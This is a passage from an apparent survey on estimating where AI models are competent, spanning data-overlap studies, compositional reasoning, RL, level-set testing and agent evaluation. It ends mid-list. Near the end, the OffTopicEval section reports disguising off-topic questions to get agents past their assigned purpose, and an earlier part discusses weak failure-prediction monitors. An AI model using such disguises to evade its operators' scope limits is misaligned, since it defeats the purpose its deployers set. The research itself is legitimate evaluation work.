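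In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) counted words and phrases in four public collections of web text and compared the collections with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Each collection contained almost all of the benchmarks' vocabulary. The researchers then searched samples of up to a million documents per collection for any run of 13 words from a benchmark question. For nine of the 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions had a match in any sample. The full collections are larger, so the true shares are higher.

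Outsiders can rarely make such counts for the leading models, because developers seldom publish their training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that without this data, it is hard to tell whether a model answered correctly by generalising or because it had seen the question before. Researchers therefore train smaller models on known text or use public statistics in place of the real training data.

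### Word frequencies and accuracy

Early studies examined whether existing models were more accurate on material that appeared more often in their training data. In 2022 Razeghi and colleagues reported that models did better at numerical reasoning when the terms in a question were common in the training data, and studies from 2023 found that models struggled with rarely mentioned facts. Existing models differ in size and training method as well as in their data, so these studies could not isolate the effect of the data. Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch, changing the dataset while keeping the model size, amount of text and training method fixed.

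They measure how well a collection matches a benchmark by the unigram cross-entropy,

UCE = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of word w in the benchmark and P(w) its share in the collection. Lower values mean a closer match. At 11 bits, the benchmark's words have an average frequency of 1 in 2,048 in the collection, if one takes the geometric mean.

The largest models had 3.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and each learned from 60 billion tokens of one of three collections. On all eight benchmarks that Kim and colleagues plot for these models, accuracy fell from one collection to the next as cross-entropy rose. C4, an older collection with a weaker reputation, gave higher accuracy than both newer ones on two benchmarks, as predicted from its word frequencies.

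The collections also differ in genre and editing, so the researchers next varied word frequencies within one collection. They ranked its documents by how much each brought the word frequencies closer to those of seven chosen benchmarks, kept the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and always trained on 70 billion tokens. In the collection DCLM, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost linearly, by about 14 percentage points for each bit of reduction in cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend. The filter could change the cross-entropy by only a fraction of a bit, so the gains were modest. In another collection, FineWeb-Edu, keeping the best 20% lowered the cross-entropy from 11.32 to 10.93 bits and raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.1% to 61.9%.

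Word frequencies can therefore help someone choose training data for a known type of test, but they can't show which questions the model will get right, because they don't record word order. For example, "Is a whale bigger than a mouse?" and "Is a mouse bigger than a whale?" contain the same words but have opposite answers. Kim and colleagues also found that the measure did not rank the collections correctly on benchmarks of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

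### Similarity between training sets and tasks

In fine-tuning, a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text is trained further on a small set of examples. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned over 1,000 models from 12 base models and ten datasets, usually with 1,000 examples each, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They used BERTScore to measure how similar in meaning a dataset was to a benchmark. BERTScore compares the vectors that a language network assigns to the words of two texts.

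This similarity had a correlation of only 0.112 with the average gain from fine-tuning, which was not statistically significant and accounts for about 1% of the variation in gains. The subject still mattered somewhat, since mathematical datasets helped most with mathematics and code datasets with programming.

Perplexity was a better predictor. It measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger gains. Perplexity depends on the base model, and so indirectly on all of its earlier training data. The weak correlation with similarity therefore shows little about the importance of training data in general. It concerns the effect of a few examples on models already trained on a vast amount of text.

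### Transfer between languages

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) used public statistics to predict models' accuracy on mathematics problems in different languages. They wrote 100 templates for school mathematics problems in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each by changing details such as names and numbers. Their predictions use the model's size, whether it reasons before answering, the language's grammatical distance from English, and the number of pages in that language in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

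The researchers left out one language at a time and predicted its results from the others. They predicted a language's average difficulty to within 3.2 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.93. For a particular model in the left-out language, the typical error was 6.0 points and the correlation was 0.96, which is high largely because some models are much stronger than others in every language. A user also needs to know whether a model does unusually badly in one language, given the model's general strength and the language's difficulty. The language statistics explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how far a model's result in a language differs from what those two factors predict.

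The predictions can be far off. The open model Apertus-70B was predicted to score 75% in English but scored 23%, even though about 40% of its training data were in English. The test counts answers in the wrong format as errors, so the model may have been better at mathematics than this score suggests. Using results from ten templates in the new language reduced the typical prediction error for a particular model from 6.0 to 4.2 points.

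### New combinations of familiar operations

A prompt can also be new because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define a region of such prompts, called coverage, that anyone can compute from the training examples and their answers. Suppose the examples show that "the birthplace of the author of *Emma*" and "the birthplace of the author of *Persuasion*" have the same answer. This is evidence that "the author of *Emma*" and "the author of *Persuasion*" are interchangeable. If another example gives the year the author of *Emma* died, a learner can infer the year the author of *Persuasion* died. Coverage contains every input that such substitutions connect to a training example.

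Chang and colleagues tested this with small language models and artificial tasks, in which each operation was a random table with 50 possible answers. Inside the region, the models learned faster when more examples supported a substitution. When only a few did, accuracy lagged even after 50,000 passes through the data. They suggest that this could explain the earlier findings on rare facts, since rare combinations appear in few contexts.

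Outside the region, accuracy stayed at the chance level of about 2%, however long the training lasted. This was unavoidable because no method can work out an entry of a random table that is missing from the training data. Real tasks have more structure, which a model may be able to use to answer correctly outside the region.

### The dispute over step-by-step reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a process called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that this reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data and becomes fragile outside them. They trained models from scratch on two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

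The models were always right on combinations of operations from their training data. When they had seen every pair of the two operations except the second one applied twice, they answered the missing pair correctly in 0.01% of cases, although their intermediate steps were always right. In another test, they had seen the two operations in only one order and had to apply them in the other. They wrote the wrong steps but always reached the right answer, because the order does not affect the result.

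Fine-tuning repaired the failures. The models quickly learned a new combination even when only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning examples showed it. A density level set would probably leave out such a rare combination, although the model had become competent on it.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the test error that grows with the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. When the tests contain only new combinations, this distance is 1 and the bound exceeds the greatest possible error, so it gives no information about how well the model will do.

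Goedecke, in the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to show anything about real reasoning models. He argues that applying fixed operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and switching after a mistake. He also notes that people reason worse outside their own fields. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters and in fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion, which weakens the objection about size. However, their task still doesn't require a model to switch approaches.

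Experiments by Pruthi and colleagues suggest that failure on new combinations is not a general feature of step-by-step reasoning. They used six operations in sequences of two to six steps, trained models on a random 80% of the sequences and tested them on the rest. Models that learned to write the intermediate results were almost perfect. When the operations were random one-to-one tables, models that learned to give only the final answer scored zero. Both kinds of model had the same training and test inputs, so no boundary based on inputs alone could have been right about both.

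The step-by-step models did get worse when operations appeared in positions or next to neighbours that were rare in training. Zhao and colleagues trained on far fewer combinations, which may explain part of the difference. The format of the steps also mattered in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tests route planning on maps. Some formats worked much better on unfamiliar maps than giving no steps, but others did not.

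The models that gave only final answers often succeeded on new sequences of ordinary text operations, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels. Pruthi and colleagues found that these sequences usually had the same overall effect as a sequence in the training data. To measure this, they ran each pair of sequences on 1,000 random inputs and counted how often the outputs matched. They then grouped sequences whose outputs matched often enough, and tested models on sequences from groups that appeared in the training data and from groups that did not.

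| Matching outputs needed to group two sequences | Accuracy, groups absent from training | Accuracy, groups represented in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The measured accuracy on "new" sequences thus ranges from 4% to 84%, depending on how strictly one defines new. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if its overall effect is new. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of computer programs. The model improved substantially when the training set included other programs for the same function, and only slightly otherwise. One can check whether two programs have the same effect by running them and comparing their outputs, but most prompts do not allow such a test.

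### Coverage of good answers

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use "coverage" for something else, the probability that a model gives to good answers. Their measure applies to a method called Best-of-N, which draws N answers from the model and keeps the best. If π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x in the training data and π̂(y|x) its probability under the model, the measure is

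Cov_N = probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

for prompts and answers drawn from the data. It gives the share of answers that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the source of the data, so low values are good. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed.

The result helps explain why a model's training loss can be a poor measure of what it can do. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is "yes" and the rest are "no". A training set of 500 examples has a 61% chance of containing no "yes", and a model fitted to it would give "yes" a probability of zero. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, is then infinite, even though the model covers 99.9% of answers. Chen and colleagues prove that training a model to predict the next token can produce good coverage even when the cross-entropy is high, as it often is for long answers.

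They assume that the training data already contain good answers to the task with reasonable probability. They also point out that their measure can't be estimated in general, because it depends on the unknown distribution behind the data. Best-of-N also requires a way to recognise the best answer. If a model answers correctly 1% of the time, 500 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer, but a user who cannot check the answers won't know which one it is. The theory helps explain when further training can succeed, but because of these limits it doesn't locate the edge of a model's competence.

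### Reinforcement learning beyond the first training data

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for answers that pass a check. If all its attempts fail, it has no success to learn from. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested how far this training can extend a model's abilities. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems of two to ten operations, then used reinforcement learning to train them on problems of different lengths.

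A problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 attempts was entirely right, including the steps. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will pass this test 99.9% of the time, so the test measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, not how reliably. For problems of up to ten operations, reinforcement learning made single attempts more reliable but did not increase the number of problems solved in 128 attempts. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the original model could sometimes solve, did increase that number, including for problems of 15 to 20 operations.

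Zhang and colleagues also placed the same arithmetic in a new setting, for example a school instead of a zoo. Later reinforcement learning in the new setting failed if problems in that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the initial training data. With 1%, it succeeded on problems of up to 20 operations, even though the initial examples in that setting had only two. The reinforcement learning included long problems in the new setting, so the training data as a whole did cover them.

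Several other studies found that reinforcement learning helps models combine skills:

- In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained only on three-step problems improved on new combinations of up to eight steps. In one comparison, reinforcement learning on multi-step problems raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations from 4.8% to 42.6%, while the same amount on single steps raised it to 14.8%.
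- In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models learned to solve larger puzzles and to use new forms of solution, but certain lopsided forms remained difficult.

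The limits differ between tasks. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning could not produce two-step reasoning in models first trained only on single steps, but strengthened it in models that had also been trained on a few two-step examples. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs to simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, they solved 60–70% of problems for several new combinations of features, up from almost none, but still failed on entirely new kinds of motion. For mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that training a 7-billion-parameter model on two skills separately did not reliably enable it to combine them, and that its accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. This result does not show what today's much larger models can do.

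### Does competence follow the data?

These studies can be read as showing that performance follows the training data once researchers find the right unit. The controlled experiments support this as an explanation. Small additions to the data turned failure into success in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, and overall effects explained results that had looked like generalisation in those of Pruthi and colleagues. But the useful unit was different each time: words, web pages in a language, neighbouring operations or whole functions. Researchers could identify it in the artificial tasks because they had designed them. For an ordinary prompt, nobody has a complete list of the operations it requires or a record of how often the model was trained on them.

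The other reading is that composition and reinforcement learning make models competent at problems that no measure of similarity to the training data would identify. This is a fair criticism of boundaries based on wording or length. For a model trained on three-step problems, such a boundary would exclude eight-step problems, including those the model solves. Reinforcement learning also makes the initial training text a less complete record of what the model learned from, because the model goes on to learn from its own attempts.

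However, similarity between a model's internal representations of tasks can still help predict its accuracy. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tracked nine models on 91 simple tasks during training. The models acquired the skills in a similar order, even though their training data differed, and usually learned a combined task after its parts. The researchers then represented each task by the model's internal activity and used the results on tasks with similar representations to predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training. Averaged over tasks, these predictions explained 68–84% of the variation, depending on the model. The researchers computed the representations only from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so they needed the true answers to some prompts from the task they were predicting.

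## Locating the boundary by testing the model

Anyone who can run a model and score the results can estimate where it works without looking at its training data. The target is again a level set, but of measured performance instead of data density:

S = {x : f(x) ≥ h},

where f(x) is the model's score under condition x and h is the lowest acceptable score. If the score is minus the model's error and h is minus the tolerance, S is exactly the competence region. Tests can therefore reveal a gap inside the support, or correct answers outside it, which a density estimate cannot do. The main obstacle is the number of tests.

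### What a number of tests can show

If a model fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without complications.

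A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the same claim from 299 to 473. The tests must also come from the deployment distribution, and the model must stay the same, so a tester who repairs it after a failure must start counting again with fresh tests.

The 1% limit applies to the average over the tested distribution. Suppose a model always fails in one rare condition that makes up 0.5% of that distribution. The chance that 300 tests all miss this condition is 22%. The average failure rate is still below 1%, but a user who works mostly in the rare condition will see the model fail most of the time.

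To make the claim for each condition separately, the tester has to run the full set of tests in each one. Five factors (such as lighting, weather, distance, viewing angle and camera type) with four levels each form a grid of 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. At 300 tests per cell, the total is about 307,000 tests, but the 95% confidence applies to only one cell at a time. If the true failure rate were 1% in every cell, about 50 cells would pass all their tests by luck. Being 95% confident about all the cells at once takes 988 failure-free tests per cell, or about a million in total.

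### Choosing tests near the boundary

Fewer tests are enough if performance changes gradually, because each result is then evidence about nearby conditions too. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, express this assumption with a Gaussian process, a probability model in which the scores at any finite set of conditions jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the scores at two conditions vary together. Given the scores y from the tests so far, the estimated score at a new condition x and its variance are

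μ(x) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k.

Here k contains the kernel values between x and each tested condition, K contains the kernel values between the tested conditions, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. Each score is the measured score minus the value expected before testing.

For example, suppose a tester expects a score of 0.80 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a noise-free test of one condition gives 0.90. If the score at a second condition has a correlation of 0.9 with the score at the first, its estimate rises to 0.89 and its standard deviation falls to 0.04. If the correlation is only 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.82 and the standard deviation stays just under 0.10.

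The method turns these numbers into an interval for each condition, from μ − bσ to μ + bσ, and keeps only the part that lies within all earlier intervals for the same condition. It accepts a condition once the interval lies above the threshold h, within a small tolerance, and rejects it once the interval lies below h. It next tests the undecided condition with the greatest ambiguity, which is the distance from h to the nearer end of the interval. The table shows four conditions for h = 0.80.

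| Condition | Interval for the score | Decision | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 to 0.96 | accept | – |
| B | 0.70 to 0.86 | undecided | 0.06 |
| C | 0.55 to 0.95 | undecided | 0.15 |
| D | 0.40 to 0.70 | reject | – |

The method tests C next because the score there is much more uncertain than at B, even though the middle of B's interval is closer to the threshold. An older rule called straddle works almost the same way but doesn't combine the intervals from successive steps.

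Gotovos and colleagues tried the method on two maps, one of chlorophyll in Lake Zurich and one of network delays to servers around the world. It performed about as well as straddle, and both clearly beat the common strategy of testing wherever the estimate is most uncertain, which puts tests far from the threshold. Choosing 30 tests at a time was only slightly worse than choosing them one by one, which is useful when tests can run in parallel. The lake data came from a Gaussian process fitted to 2,024 real measurements, so they nearly satisfied the method's main assumption by construction.

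The method also has a guarantee. For a common, very smooth kernel and d variables, it classifies every condition correctly to within a margin ε, with high probability, after T tests, where

T/(log T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε²

and C does not depend on ε. In the minimax rates for density level sets, the dimension appears in the exponent of the sample size. Here it appears only in the exponent of a logarithm, because the kernel assumes an extremely smooth function. The bound still becomes useless quickly. At a million tests, (log T)^(d+2) is about 36,000 for two variables and 5 × 10¹³ for ten. The theorem also requires wide intervals. On the lake map, b would have to be about 6.6 after 100 tests for 95% confidence, whereas the experiments used 3, so their good results do not carry the guarantee.

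If performance changes abruptly, the intervals can be narrow and still miss the true value. The earlier straight-line model, for example, is wrong between 0.40 and 0.45. Suppose someone tests it every 0.1 from 0.08 to 0.98 and uses the smooth kernel with a length scale of 0.2. Every test succeeds because none falls in that range, and the standard deviation at 0.42 drops to less than 5% of its starting value. The method then accepts 0.42 without ever testing it.

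Later work adapts the method to other goals and kinds of test. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose each test to maximize the region they can show to be above the threshold. This suits a designer who wants a large accepted region and doesn't need to map where the model fails. They also prove that their method keeps exploring in the long run even if the Gaussian process's assumptions are wrong. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) deals with tests that give only a yes or a no. Such tests are much less informative than scores. It takes 64 of them to estimate a success rate of around 80% in one condition with a standard error of five percentage points.

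Most of this research uses few variables. The experiments in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018), for example, use between one and six.

### Deciding whether to deploy a controller

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, apply the idea to industrial controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They varied stress conditions such as sensor noise, delays and drift in simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant (the Tennessee Eastman process). A controller loses points when it breaks safety limits, performs very badly in its worst cases or recovers slowly, and a score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

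The user must also state how often each condition will occur in operation. This "deployment contract" resembles the declared operating domains of aviation, with probabilities added. The method chooses the next test by maximising

−|μ(x) − h| + 2σ(x) + γw(x).

The first two terms are essentially the straddle rule. The weight w(x), capped at 5, is higher for conditions that are common under the contract, and γ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search. Late in the search, the last term can reach almost 10, while the first two terms can differ between conditions by at most about 3 after rescaling. The published rule can therefore choose a common condition even when the result there is almost certain.

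The search results feed into a decision for each controller:

1. A neural network uses the results to predict the probability that the controller is unsafe, which means that it fails in more than 5% of conditions drawn from the contract.
2. A conformal step, which sets a threshold from the ranks of held-out scores, adds a safety margin to this probability. It uses 500 other controllers already labelled safe or unsafe.
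3. If the probability plus the margin is at most 5%, the method deploys the controller. If the probability alone exceeds 5%, it rejects the controller. Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the process.

The labels come from new conditions drawn from the contract. Tests from the search are unsuitable because they are concentrated near the boundary, where the model fails more often than it does in operation.

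Unsafe controllers made up 4.4% of those the method deployed, compared with 8.6% for what Jang and colleagues call the best baseline, which judges safety by the agreement of several networks. That comparison leaves out straddle. The table shows a second comparison that includes it, in which every method gives a definite yes or no for 85% of controllers.

| Method | Trial runs in the search | Deployed controllers that were unsafe |
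|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 320 | 8.2% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 280 | 8.8% |
| Straddle | 185 | 7.2% |
| DEPLOY-RL | 152 | 4.8% |

DEPLOY-RL needed about half as many runs as the first two methods but only 18% fewer than straddle, so most of the saving seems to come from testing near the boundary rather than from the weights. Abstaining was even more important for safety, as the share of unsafe deployments rose to 16.4% without it.

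The 152 runs do not include calibration. Jang and colleagues consider the labels reliable when each is based on at least 500 conditions, so labelling 500 controllers takes at least 250,000 simulated runs. A company that trains many similar controllers can spread these runs across them, but for a single controller, counting failures may take fewer runs. If a controller passes 59 runs drawn from the contract without a failure, its failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, and no other controllers are needed. But this test rejects many acceptable controllers. One that fails 3% of the time would pass all 59 runs only 17% of the time.

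The formal guarantee is also weaker than the measured results. It limits the probability that the method deploys an unsafe controller to 10%, averaged over all the controllers that the same training process might produce. If the method deploys half of them, up to 20% of the deployed ones could be unsafe without violating the guarantee, and that share could be higher for a particular type of controller.

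The guarantee also assumes that the contract is right. When operating conditions differed from it by 10%, the share of unsafe deployments rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At 30%, the share reached 19.4%, which repeated recalibration reduced to 9.2%. All these tests were simulated, so the results depend on how closely the simulators match real plants.

Jang and colleagues say their Gaussian process can handle about five to ten stress dimensions. The chemical plant has 52 measured variables, but the method draws its boundary in the much smaller space of conditions that engineers chose to vary. If the engineers leave out an important condition, as with the missing ice in the aviation example, the tests cannot show how performance depends on it.

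### Predicting which tasks an agent can do

Tasks for agents based on language models can't be described by a short list of numbers, and a single test can take hours. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, therefore studied whether a task's description can be used to predict how hard it is. They collected results for 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, covering areas such as programming, mathematics and web navigation. Each agent combined a language model with a scaffold, the software through which the model acts.

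They first estimated each task's difficulty from these results with a formula from educational testing:

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

where θ is the agent's ability and β the task's difficulty. An agent succeeds half the time when the two are equal, and 80% of the time when its ability is 1.39 higher. If a user requires 80% success, the agent's competence region is every task with β ≤ θ − 1.39. The formula puts all tasks on a single scale, so the region of a stronger agent always contains that of a weaker one. Real agents can have different strengths, but the formula fitted the recorded results well.

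Krsteski and Meyer then tried to predict β without running any agents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out reasoning about each task and measured how uncertain several smaller models were about each token. They combined this with features such as the length and structure of the task description. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with the estimated difficulties when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when the benchmark was new. Given two tasks from a new benchmark, the best version picked the harder one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy varied by about nine percentage points between benchmarks, so on some it was hardly better than guessing.

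These predictions are too weak to locate the boundary, but they can help decide what to test first, since they use about 25 times fewer tokens than running ten agents on each task. They can also help find faulty tests. For example, one programming task with missing information was much harder than predicted, and agents succeeded in only 9% of attempts.

AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, can make such predictions look stronger than they are. It is the probability that the formula ranks a random successful attempt above a random failed one. Even if we assign every task the same difficulty, the AUROC is 0.715, because better agents succeed more often. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raises the AUROC to 0.806, although this cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

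A similar problem affects monitors that watch an agent at work and predict whether the current run will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

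Published scores for monitors that predict failure are often between 0.85 and 0.94. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model, monitors typically scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. Reading the model's internal activity did not help much, and those scores averaged about 0.51. In one collection of 80,036 programming runs, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but in another collection, with a stronger model, it stayed near 0.50. Across 17 models, the failures of more capable models tended to be harder to predict.

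A replay of recorded runs with a fixed token budget tested whether such monitors would still save tokens. On one set of programming tasks, stopping doubtful runs early increased the number of solved tasks only if the monitor's score within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Choosing which tasks to attempt helped far more. With two million tokens, trying all tasks in turn completed 53 tasks, while a policy that favoured tasks with low token use and a high solve rate by another model completed 162. The policy was given each task's average token use in advance, which a real user would have to estimate.

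The success of this policy suggests that the boundary between easy and hard tasks can be similar for different models. The two models' success rates on the same 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86. But the boundary is not sharp. In ten attempts at each task, one of the models both succeeded and failed on 203 of the 500. The input was the same each time, so no boundary around inputs could have separated the successes from the failures. For these tasks, a user has to decide what success rate is acceptable.

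### The moving boundary on ARC-AGI-3

Test results apply to the system tested, and AI systems change quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that frontier models scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, although people could solve every game.

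The table shows later results for three OpenAI models. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it becomes too long.

| Month (2026) | Model | Games | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
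| September | GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the second from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The third comes from ARC Prize, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

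In eight months, the best score on the standard set-up rose from under 1% to 70.3%. A tester who checked in March which games models could play would have found almost none, and that result would have been badly out of date by November. The scores show progress only on games with fixed rules and clear goals, which ARC Prize points out do not represent the complexity of the real world.

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights and training data in both set-ups and faced the same games, so a boundary of competence estimated from the training data would have been identical for both. Yet one system solved nearly everything and the other did not. OpenAI attributes the improvement in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to memory. Without its past reasoning, the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. Other developers' models can also depend heavily on the set-up. Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's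 Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own software around it, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard.

Even a single setting can change a model's score, and not always in the expected direction. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Switching from no reasoning to low effort, which a tester might expect to help, roughly halved the score.

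## Using a boundary to limit what an agent does

An agent, such as a robot or a language model with access to tools, takes many actions in a row, so a small risk at each step can become a large risk over a whole task. Suppose the steps are independent and a boundary has a 0.1% chance of a false acceptance at each one. The chance of at least one false acceptance in 500 steps is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Bringing that below 1% would require a per-step chance about fifty times smaller. False refusals accumulate too. A boundary that wrongly stops the agent at 5% of steps would interrupt about 64% of 20-step tasks.

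Independence is a strong assumption. The chance that a run contains any false acceptances can be as low as 0.1% if they all fall in the same few runs, and is 50% if no run contains more than one.

The agent's actions also affect its next inputs. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays near the middle of the lane. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge, where the recordings contain no examples, so its next error is likely to be larger. The deployment distribution therefore depends on the agent's mistakes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists other ways this distribution can change, such as tools whose interfaces change and stored memories that go out of date.

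*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) calls the shifts that tool-using agents face "cascading" because each observation changes what the agent believes and which actions it considers next. It also notes that an agent should respond to some surprises by trying a different approach and to others by giving up. A boundary that only marks an error message as unfamiliar does not help the agent decide which to do.

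### Refusing requests outside an assigned purpose

Companies often build an agent by giving a general language model a system prompt, standing instructions that assign it a purpose such as scheduling medical appointments. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to such a purpose. They wrote prompts for 21 agents. The prompts specified what each agent should do, what it must refuse and how to reply to other requests.

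They gave every agent 50 questions that fitted its purpose and 3,351 that did not. The 3,351 were factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They also had a language model disguise each MMLU question as a request that seemed to fit the agent's purpose, without changing the underlying question. For example, a physics question might be presented as something a receptionist needs to know to book a scan. The table gives average results in English for some of the models.

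| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

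These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, not current ones. Even then, the two best models refused at least 95% of both kinds of off-topic question, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that every model it tested was highly unsafe in this respect. But Lei and colleagues also got a leading model to answer a programming question outside its purpose by using another disguise, whose details they withhold.

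Turning on step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models refused disguised questions. The refusal rate fell for the Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but rose from 24% to 93% for the model with 30 billion.

In a second experiment, one false acceptance made further ones much more likely, so one cannot treat an agent's errors as independent. Lei and colleagues gave a human resources assistant a disguised question that it was likely to answer, then measured how often it refused the next one. The refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3% with Llama-3.3 and from 93% to 29% with Mistral (24B).

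Reminding a model of its purpose can help it refuse disguised questions. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each question, telling the model to forget the text above and return to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4%, and still accepted 98% of suitable ones. But with the same sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 57% of suitable questions, down from 97%, and Mistral (24B) in Hindi accepted 19%, down from 67%. A milder instruction, to restate the question in its shortest form before answering, reduced Flash-Lite's acceptance of suitable questions by less, but also led to fewer refusals of disguised ones.

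The boundary of an agent's purpose can differ from the boundary of its competence. For example, language models can answer many MMLU questions correctly. Refusing one of those questions is a false refusal if the goal is to find the competence region, but it is correct if a company wants its appointment scheduler to stick to appointments.

A developer can also define the purpose by examples. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, learn a signature of the model's internal activity from in-scope texts only. They use Gemma-2, an open language model, and proceed as follows:

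1. Run each in-scope text through the model and record the activity in every layer.
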